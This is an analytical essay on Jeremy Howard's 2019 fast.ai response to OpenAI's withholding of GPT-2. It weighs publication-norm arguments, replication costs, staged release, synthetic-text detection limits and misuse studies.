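# The 2019 fast.ai critique of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2

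## What OpenAI withheld, and who wrote the fast.ai post

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, an AI research lab, announced it on 14 February 2019. AI labs then usually gave their trained models away, but OpenAI declined to release the full version because it feared people would use the model to deceive or abuse others. The next day fast.ai, a group known for its free courses in deep learning, published Jeremy Howard's response, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Howard weighed the time gained by withholding the model against the access it would deny people. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release it was "Frankly, I don't know."

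Howard is the post's only listed author. He wrote in the first person singular and called the piece "just my one little input", so the arguments are his rather than those of Rachel Thomas, his fast.ai co-founder.

Howard wrote in the post that he had "even helped develop some of the approaches" behind models like GPT-2, which almost certainly refers to ULMFiT, a method he and Sebastian Ruder published in 2018. ULMFiT takes a language model trained on general text and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This step, known as fine-tuning, prepares the model for a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, listed ULMFiT beside Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT as part of the line of work that GPT-2 continued.

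### The model, and the parts OpenAI published

In training, a model like GPT-2 predicts the next word in a stretch of text. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real next word and slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its predictions. This process repeats an enormous number of times. When training ends, the weights are for practical purposes the model, and anyone who has them can run it or fine-tune it for another use. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

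The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported that it had trained the model on 40GB of text from 8 million web pages. It used pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT and was trained on more than ten times as much data.

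OpenAI demonstrated the result with a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which GPT-2 had continued from a two-sentence prompt. The lab was fairly open about the model's weaknesses. A good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

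OpenAI published three main things that day: a technical paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues' *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019); the weights of the smallest of the four versions the paper describes; and code for generating text from those weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-2* page on the code-sharing site GitHub, the small version had 117 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the full model. OpenAI later found that it had miscounted and corrected the figure to 124 million. In the licence, OpenAI asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label what they made with it, but it had no obvious way to enforce this.

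OpenAI withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code. Howard wrote that OpenAI had "made their code available", but this was true only of the sampling code. The difference turned out to be modest, because code that runs a model has to specify the model's structure. A German undergraduate who later tried to rebuild GPT-2 told Toby Shevlane, for his Oxford doctoral thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the released code was "basically 80% of what you need". The rest was code to read in the data and run the training. The data came from public web pages, and OpenAI had explained how it chose them. Outsiders mostly lacked the computing power to produce the weights, so withholding the weights was the part of the decision that had a real effect.

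### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said it worried that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It named four misuses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It also named uses it welcomed, including writing assistants and better speech recognition.

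OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "We are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other groups could reproduce the model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

A senior member of OpenAI also told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing publication habits before more powerful models arrived. The same person recalled reading a Google blog post from January 2019 that listed long, realistic machine-written articles among the exciting uses of a related model. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon be discussing the same ability, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

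Later accounts often describe this as a "staged release", in which a lab publishes successively larger versions of a model, with time in between to study the effects. OpenAI first named this as its policy in May 2019, when it updated its announcement and released the second-smallest version. Howard was writing in February, before OpenAI had announced any such plan. He was responding to a refusal with no release date and a promise of further discussion.

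### Responsible disclosure and zero-days

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and Howard put "zero-day threats" in his title. Both terms come from computer security.

In responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details after users have installed a fix. For example, a researcher might discover that a popular email program will run any code hidden inside an attached picture. If she published the trick at once, any thief who read her post could use it while millions of people still had the faulty program. If she waits until users have installed the fix, the details are much less useful to thieves and still teach other programmers to avoid the mistake.

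A zero-day is a flaw or attack that gets out before the maker has heard of it, leaving defenders zero days to prepare. Howard described the security custom in much the same way, and he was reluctant to see AI researchers treat the unannounced release of a dangerous tool as normal.

### The first reactions

Howard wrote that laypeople he had spoken to were amazed by GPT-2, while academics in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) were mostly hostile. In his summary, the academics complained that the model was nothing special and the press should not be covering it, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype.

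Almost everyone agreed that GPT-2 contained no new algorithm and was an existing design with more data and computing power. In a tweet that Shevlane reproduces, one researcher joked, "So it's dangerous now," after noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8.

The joke relies on a selectively chosen score. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing among at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2 lowered the record only from 18.3 to 17.48 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from the long passage before it, OpenAI reported a fall from 99 to 8.6, with people at about 1 to 2. LAMBADA is surely more relevant to whether a machine can write a coherent fake article.

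Ryan Lowe, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, made a similar point from experience. Lowe was a doctoral student at McGill University who had built dialogue systems, and he remembered searching through their output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. He granted that OpenAI was "just scaling up" earlier work, but thought that finding out how good a scaled-up model becomes was itself a contribution. He also addressed the suspicion that GPT-2 was repeating memorised passages. OpenAI's researchers had checked how much of the model's output overlapped with its training text and found less overlap than in human-written text set aside for testing, which is fairly good evidence against plain copying.

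The complaint about hype had stronger support. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, which The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called normal practice. But it had also let a few of them use the full model before publication, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out, while most researchers had no access to it. Some of the coverage was lurid, including one headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that researchers accused the lab of a media stunt, and that no major research group was known to have previously cited safety as a reason for keeping AI work secret.

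The theory that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a publicity stunt holds that a lab funded by donations gains from frightening stories about its own work. Lowe presented the theory fairly and conceded that outsiders could not know OpenAI's motives. He chose to believe the lab, but he had been an intern there and knew some of the people involved, so his trust is limited evidence. The interviews in Shevlane's thesis suggest that staff did want attention, at least for the question of publication norms. Shevlane also noted that any lab warning that a model is dangerous has to say the model can do something new, which rivals will hear as a bid for credit whatever the lab's motive.

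Other critics focused less on motives than on who would be harmed. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat, in *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, that withholding hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying the work. Ruder (2019), Howard's co-author on ULMFiT, also opposed withholding. In *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, a newsletter issue from the following month, he argued that closed models keep well-meaning people from building defences and leave everyone guessing how bad the misuse could be.

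One day after the announcement, Howard wrote that he had not yet found a compelling case for release. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, soon published an argument for release, and then a reply to it.

Zhang argued for release. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Society has to restrict access to the destructive kind, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anybody from it. Deceptive tools, he argued, lose most of their power once the public knows they exist. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop, which everybody has heard of, has done little damage. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous. In the unicorn story, the animals have a single distinctive horn in one sentence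 and four horns in the next. Part of this argument weakened after publication, when Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's first author, told Zhang that he had linked to the wrong set of samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the raw output was much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

Eric Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that errors like the extra horns hardly matter for the most likely misuse, which he took to be astroturfing, or faking popular support. He wrote that fake comments in the American net neutrality debate had been easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same format. GPT-2 could produce any number of different short comments on any subject, and a two-sentence comment leaves little room for contradiction. This seems right, and it directly answers Zhang's point about quality. Zelikman supported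 his argument by quoting Howard, who had told The Verge that machine-written prose could "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". That is one of the best-known warnings on the side of withholding, although at fast.ai Howard was trying to give the case for release a hearing.

The two essays' practical positions were closer than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to name a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. Zelikman expected somebody to put a copy online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and acknowledged that governments and large companies could build their own. He wanted lawmakers to use that time, and would have let some non-profit institutions study the model under contract in the meantime.

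They disagreed more deeply about whether awareness is a defence. Zhang expected readers to grow sceptical of text as they had of photographs. Zelikman replied that pictures online mostly support what someone has already said in words, and that people who stop trusting the words have nothing else to rely on. He considered verified identities, closed circles of trusted contacts and longer posts that would be harder to fake, and found serious problems with each. He could not see how an open forum would keep working once most of its accounts were bots and nobody could tell which.

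## The post's argument and its comparison with software flaws

Howard shared Zelikman's fear that machine-written prose would flood the internet, but he used his post to try to make the case for release. Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, had asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling explanation of that position. Howard thought a good-faith explanation would have to engage with what OpenAI's researchers had said.

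Howard started from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report whose lead author had since joined OpenAI and taken part in the GPT-2 decision. The report advised AI researchers to borrow methods from fields with more experience of research that can be used for harm, such as computer security. Howard was following that advice when he compared GPT-2 with a software flaw.

### Proof that it can be done

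Some academics saw nothing new in GPT-2, and Howard replied that they were looking for the wrong kind of novelty. He wrote that, in the history of technology, showing that somebody can solve a problem at all is usually harder than the particular engineering. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for a while, but the wider community paid attention only after OpenAI showed what such a model could write.

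He did not spell out what this implies for withholding. If the demonstration is the important step, OpenAI had already taken it on 14 February, for attackers and defenders alike. Any propaganda office that read the announcement knew that a bigger model trained on more web pages would produce passable news stories. Keeping the weights private could only affect how much time and money a copy would take.

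### What a copy would cost

OpenAI had worried about abuse "at scale", so Howard tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model like GPT-2. The first GPT had taken one month to train on 8 GPUs (the graphics processors on which labs train models), and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Howard guessed that OpenAI's training methods had become faster but that the new model needed more passes through its training text, and he assumed that these two effects cancelled out. He therefore estimated that training would take ten times as many GPUs, or 80 GPUs for a month.

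Amazon rented out servers with 8 GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Renting ten for a month would cost roughly $50,000, and Howard doubled this to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait could instead buy 8 GPUs for $4,000 to $10,000, spend about $10,000 more on a machine to hold them, and train the model over ten months for around $20,000.

Some of the inputs were wrong. Howard thought OpenAI had released all its code, so he did not count the work of writing the training code. He also thought OpenAI had explained how to build the dataset, but it had explained where the web pages came from and said little about how it cleaned them. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that they could not tell whether their own filters matched OpenAI's. These gaps add more labour than computing time, and the doubling probably covers them.

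A more serious problem is that Howard scaled up his estimate for the number of parameters but ignored the amount of text. Training cost depends on both, and GPT-2 learned from more than ten times as much text as GPT. Unless OpenAI made far fewer passes through it, the true figure should have been several times higher. Yet Shevlane later put the cloud computing for a replication at $25,000 to $50,000, so Howard's estimate was close, perhaps with some luck. The $20,000 option looks less likely to have worked, since cheap GPUs have little memory. The German undergraduate who tried to rebuild GPT-2 nearly gave up because his first set of Google's chips could not hold a model of that size.

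Only the rough size of the sum matters to the argument. A government could easily afford $100,000, but a local newspaper or a school could not. Howard added that most organisations working on AI already had 8 or more GPUs, that Amazon gave start-ups up to $100,000 in credit, and that Google provided dozens of its own chips to research groups that qualified. By his account, then, the price mostly excluded people outside the AI field.

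### A delay for everyone and a barrier for some

Howard thought that if OpenAI withheld the model, another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to replicate it, and small organisations without about $100,000 to spend could not use the technology at the scale OpenAI had shown.

Howard saw the delay as a benefit because nobody can be ready for a powerful tool that a lab puts online without warning. In theory people could have prepared already, since language-model researchers had raised the problem, but Howard observed that people rarely take a threat seriously before they see it work. He therefore hesitated to make zero-days normal in AI.

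Howard thought the exclusion was a loss because it would stop people who could help defend against disinformation, but not the most likely attacker, a foreign power. Such a power would pay the $100,000 to escalate the kind of disinformation campaign that American intelligence agencies had already documented. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify the disinformation and push back against it. He expected this to work best if the many people affected by such campaigns had the tools, and cited Wikipedia and open-source software as proof that large groups are better at creating than at destroying. He also argued that people who cannot run a model have only a vague idea of its abilities and limits, so they cannot make informed decisions about it.

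The Wikipedia comparison is the weakest part of the post. Wikipedia's volunteers can undo vandalism in seconds because they control the pages, but ordinary users can't remove other people's posts from a platform they don't control. Howard also did not explain how defenders would use a text generator to push back. If he meant that they should post machine-written replies, they would add to the flood of machine-written text he feared.

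The delay ends when the first capable group publishes a copy or a hostile state finishes training one, while the exclusion continues until somebody releases the weights. Howard's premises therefore seem to favour a warning, a pause of some months and then release, which is close to what Zhang proposed in The Gradient and to the security custom Howard described. Howard did not propose this himself. He asked only whether OpenAI should release the model, and concluded that release would bring malicious use sooner, while withholding would leave the people affected with fewer defences and less understanding. He ended the post by writing, "Those both sound like bad outcomes to me."

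Howard wrote at the start of the post that he would concentrate on the pro-release side because it had received little thoughtful input. He never claimed that this side won, so it would be a mistake to cite the post as a plain call for release. An undecided person also has a reason to lean toward withholding. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) pointed out that a lab can release research later but can never take it back. She considered the difficulty of predicting misuse another reason to hold back, but warned that a strict rule of caution could also delay useful technology.

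### A flaw with no vendor

Responsible disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) calls coordinated vulnerability disclosure, depends on the vendor, the company that makes the faulty software. There is decent evidence that disclosure works. *FLARE-AI* (2026) cites studies in which outsiders' reports improved security and made companies issue fixes much faster.

GPT-2 fits the comparison with software flaws poorly because it was closer to an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in, than to a flaw in a product. The weakness it would use was people's assumption that a fluent, relevant message comes from a person who means it. OpenAI could not report that weakness to a vendor, and no company could fix it with an update.

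Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out what follows from this difference in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were responding mainly to researchers who released similar models later in 2019, but their framework applies directly to Howard's post. They consider whether publishing research gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people who want to prevent the misuse, which they call the offence-defence balance of knowledge.

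Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would obtain without publication. If attackers can make the discovery themselves, or get it from one another, publication adds little. Researchers often say that publication is harmless because a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, because otherwise every lab could justify publishing by saying that another lab soon will.

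Attackers also differ in their ability to use what a lab publishes. They have to notice it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. An attacker needs much more expertise to use a technical paper than to run published weights with the code supplied.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the published material but could not have produced it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new scientific idea can help quite advanced groups that would not have thought of it. Code is most useful to less skilled groups, since experts can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford the training.

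This leaves a gap in Howard's reasoning. He concentrated on the most dangerous attacker, a foreign state, which doesn't need the release because it can pay for its own copy. Releasing the weights would also equip spammers, trolls and small political outfits that would never spend $100,000 on training. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers alone and would consider all attackers together. Howard could answer that a state can do far more damage than the others. That may be right, but he stated it as an opinion, without evidence.

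For defenders, the framework considers whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be spread. These factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Secrecy would also offer little protection, because attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves.

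Flaws in locks are much harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple or completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. At the extreme, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps people make bombs but doesn't help anyone defend against them.

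Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is more like the case of locks than that of software. Their example is a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. It worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that people don't want to give up. Written text raises the same difficulty. If people heed warnings to distrust what they read, they may stop believing true reports as well.

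They were also cautious about detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. An attacker can run drafts through a public detector and post only the ones that pass. Somebody also has to run the detector on everyone else's posts, pay for it and deal with false alarms.

A high price shuts out some defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the main defender is often a large platform. Facebook employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on fighting misuse, so it could build models like GPT-2 without OpenAI's help. This is a good answer when defence means filtering posts, which only the platform can do for all its users. It is a weaker answer to Howard, who wanted the people affected to have the tools themselves. For example, a journalist who doubts what a platform says about its fake accounts cannot use the platform's model to check.

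Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science and more public involvement in it, so even a finding that publication harms security would not by itself show that a lab should withhold its work.

### The researchers who published anyway

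The strongest arguments for openness came from people who built models like GPT-2 later in 2019. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led the work on Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and, after fine-tuning, detects them. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he argued that existing models could not yet do much damage, because propaganda has to convey a specific message and a person would still have to steer the output. He was more worried about larger models, which a serious adversary could afford, given that the biggest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train.

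Security researchers prepare for attacks by studying realistic versions of them, a practice called threat modelling, and Zellers thought they needed the weights for this. He considered a compromise in which researchers could query a model without seeing its weights, but he expected it would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences.

Grover is the best support for Howard's claim that defenders need the attackers' tools, because the same weights served for both attack and defence. But it supports access for researchers more clearly than access for everyone. Zellers at first gave the largest model only to teams that applied, more than 30 of them, and he wanted norms that would discourage people from releasing attacks without defences. In an interview, Shevlane asked him why handing the public a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests would make the world more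 dangerous, if releasing a generator with its detector made it safer. Zellers said he would open the machine guns up to researchers but not give them to everyone, which is a sensible position but a case for controlled sharing.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, used the security comparison more openly. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, he accepted that there were dangers and treated them as a reason for openness. In Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* (2019), he wrote that researchers need access to these tools to guard against misuse, as they do in information security.

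Socher may have changed his mind, but if harmlessness and danger are both reasons to release a model, the amount of danger no longer affects the decision. This can make sense for software, because a worse flaw makes a patch more urgent and a patch is usually possible. In place of a patch for text, Socher had mainly the hope that CTRL would advance research on detection.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that because two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated many of GPT-2's results, a great many other people could too. This argument does not depend on the software comparison. It is strong against anyone who hoped to keep GPT-2 from a determined group, but weaker for people in the Goldilocks zone, who would have had to find the money or free computing time before they could use the model.

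Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back for several. But a month is often enough for a software vendor to write a patch. OpenAI had no patch to wait for, so the security custom is no basis for judging whether its delay was too long.

Not everyone with a security background favoured release. Packt Hub reported in February 2019 that AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, wanted OpenAI to hold the model back for a proper review.

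Later proposals apply the disclosure customs for software to a different problem, flaws in AI systems that people already use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would pass reports to the developers and agencies concerned, since several models may share a flaw. The comparison with software is better here because there is a developer to notify. But *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) records a discussion of whether these customs can work when developers cannot patch the weakness, since they normally require keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready.

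### Howard's case without the analogy

Much of Howard's argument holds even if GPT-2 was not much like a software flaw, because neither his point about demonstrations nor his cost estimate depends on that comparison. Together they make it very likely that a well-funded attacker would get the technology, which is the possibility Shevlane and Dafoe raise when they ask what attackers would obtain anyway.

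The case for delay is weaker for GPT-2 than for a software flaw, but it does not disappear. A software vendor uses the waiting period to write a patch, and the wait ends when users have installed it. Delaying GPT-2 by a couple of months was valuable only if people used the time, for example if platforms tightened their checks on new accounts or lawmakers acted as Zelikman hoped. Howard claimed only "some breathing room to discuss what to do". Warning people first has little downside and may help, so his reluctance to make zero-days normal is still reasonable.

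Howard's argument about public understanding also holds up. People who have tried a model know more about what it can do, and that knowledge is useful to voters and lawmakers even if it never leads to a technical defence. But this benefit does not require releasing the weights. OpenAI had already let a few journalists try the full version, and it could have offered hosted access, letting people use the model through its own servers. Howard did not consider this option.

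The differences between text generators and software flaws most weaken the claim that defenders need the model itself. A programmer who understands a software flaw is usually close to fixing it. Someone who has a text generator can build a detector, but the detector helps only if it works on text from people trying to evade it and if platforms are willing to run it. In February 2019 nobody knew whether a detector for GPT-2 would meet either condition.

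## What OpenAI's nine-month staged release showed

OpenAI spent much of 2019 testing detectors for GPT-2 while it released the model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, describes four stages. Model sizes are in parameters.

| 2019 | Largest weights released | Other material |
|---|---|---|
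| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four versions, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Template for a legal agreement, first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, final version of the report |

In its May update, OpenAI judged the second version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model. It also believed many groups could already train a model similar to the second version.

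### What defenders received

The May samples were useful because a detector learns by comparing machine-written text with human text. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, so anyone could start building a detector for the full GPT-2 without having the model's weights.

Only four research partners got access to the larger versions themselves. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's articles, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions.

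According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the partnership agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. The partner also had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

Howard had wanted the "broader community of those impacted" to have the tools. OpenAI talked to activists and companies that disinformation campaigns might target, but its four named partners were all academic institutions. Everyone else had the samples and the weights of whichever smaller models OpenAI had released by then.

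This narrow access also led researchers to build their own models. Shevlane reports that OpenAI offered Zellers's group hosted access to the second- or third-largest version, but not the weights or control over sampling, which is how the program picks each word from the model's probabilities. OpenAI's program picked only from a fixed number of the most likely words, which makes the text unusually predictable and easier to detect. Zellers's group wanted to study a sampling method whose output would be harder to detect, so they trained Grover. The two Brown University students who later copied GPT-2 had also wanted to study it but failed to get access.

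One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's detector research supports him only in part. Its best detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, and it beat GPT-2-based detectors of similar size. A defender therefore needed samples from the large model more than the model itself. But the May samples covered only two sampling settings and no fine-tuned versions. Defenders needed the weights, or a partner who had them, to prepare for attackers who might use other settings or fine-tune the model.

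### Whether readers believed the articles

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell experiments. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, and a person picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. In its August update, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

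Because people selected the output, this tested GPT-2 at its best. OpenAI defended the selection as a fair imitation of existing disinformation operations, in which people would choose what to post. That defense is reasonable for a small propaganda office, but the test provides little evidence about the large volume of automated text that Howard and Zelikman feared.

Kreps and McCain's second experiment came closer to that. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text, but nobody picked out the good stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

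The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and one noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But none of them suggested a machine had written it. Others noticed mistakes and explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

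Kreps and McCain gave no score for a real, human-written article to compare these scores with, and the scores come from a single news subject. A reader can also find a story credible without changing their mind about anything. The experiment is better evidence about the differences between versions.

In its November update, OpenAI wrote that the small gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a fair point about the last step, but the larger jump in credibility came between the second version and the 774-million one, which OpenAI had released in August, before the automated experiment was finished. A lab that compares each model only with the last one it released can approve a series of small increases without ever assessing the total increase.

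### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

OpenAI's November detector identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in actual use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%.

The reason is that people write most posts. Suppose a platform receives a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector that misclassifies 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 of the synthetic posts and wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged posts would be synthetic, so a platform that deleted them all would mostly be deleting its users' writing. With an error rate of 0.1%, about 91% of the flagged posts would be synthetic.

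OpenAI's test was also easier than this. Half the texts were synthetic, and each was roughly 350 words long. Accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached about 70 words, which is longer than many comments. A detector would be less reliable on the two-sentence comments in Zelikman's astroturfing example because they contain so little text.

Attackers could make detection even harder by changing the sampling setting or fine-tuning the model. In Solaiman and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on text from one sampling setting scored about 99% on more text of the same kind, but about 50%, no better than chance, on text the same model generated with another setting. Training the detector on text from a more varied kind of sampling mostly fixed this. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one early detector fell to 76%.

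The Middlebury researchers found that Grover's detector missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. They argued that it could still be useful, because if it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason to suspect the account. This could work for networks that post a great deal, provided that the false alarm rate is far below one per cent, but the researchers' sample was too small for them to be sure of that.

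Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to rely heavily on metadata, such as how quickly somebody writes or how many accounts share an internet address. This weakens Howard's case for giving everyone the model, because ordinary users don't have that information and wouldn't get it from GPT-2's weights. They could still use other tools. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which GLTR, a program that shows how predictable each word in a text is, raised untrained people's accuracy at spotting synthetic text from 54% to 72%.

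### The search for misuse

The Middlebury team tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own propaganda. They collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism) and fine-tuned the model separately on each collection. They then generated about 50 texts from each version and compared their vocabulary and topics.

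Each version of the model quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and the texts separated fairly cleanly by ideology. There were lapses, as when the white-supremacist version called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. The team had not yet tested whether the texts would persuade anybody or whether readers could tell them from real ones. But the experiment shows that a small group with the weights needs only a modest collection of texts to adapt the model.

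OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts. They found people discussing misuse, including spam and phishing, but no sign that anybody had written the code for it. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of GPT-2, so the warning itself probably gave some people the idea.

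In November OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is useful evidence about amateurs, who often organise in public, but very weak evidence about professional spammers or intelligence agencies, who have good reason to keep quiet. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting state-sponsored groups.

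It is also hard to tell from this finding whether withholding the model helped. The delay may have kept GPT-2 from people who would have abused it, or the model may never have been much use to them. Only the smaller versions were public for most of the period, and little apparent misuse of those could not establish how people would use the full one. Meanwhile, legitimate users had built writing aids, games and a code-completion tool, which gave OpenAI a better idea of the benefits it was holding back.

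Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would "primarily affect the low and middle ends of the actor distribution". This is consistent with Howard's view of foreign powers, but it also means staging could hold back the weaker attackers he had largely left out.

### How long the delay lasted

Howard expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to replicate GPT-2. He was right, though his forecast was cautious because it gave only a minimum. Zellers's group started work on Grover in April and announced it in late May, a little over three months after GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

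Some companies with models like GPT-2 delayed or withheld them. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, trained its own GPT-2 but promised not to release a bigger model before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought the fake-news risk was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. A member of OpenAI told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

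In June, Connor Leahy, the German undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich discussed earlier, came close to ending the delay. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he reported training a model of GPT-2's full size for about a week on Google's chips. He valued the computing at about $43,000, but Google gave it to him for free. He announced he would publish the weights unless somebody changed his mind.

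OpenAI's staff called Leahy and explained their worries about disinformation, which moved him but did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, didn't think that releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he argued that researchers should get used to respecting one another's caution before somebody built a far more dangerous system. Leahy agreed at once and withheld the model.

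By then Leahy had also learned that his model was not very good. His *Addendum* (2019) describes its performance as "significantly worse" than GPT-2's, and it was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had already released. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but used too little training text. Another month and more money might have fixed the problem. So parameter count was a poor guide to whether someone had replicated GPT-2, and Howard was right to allow for trial and error.

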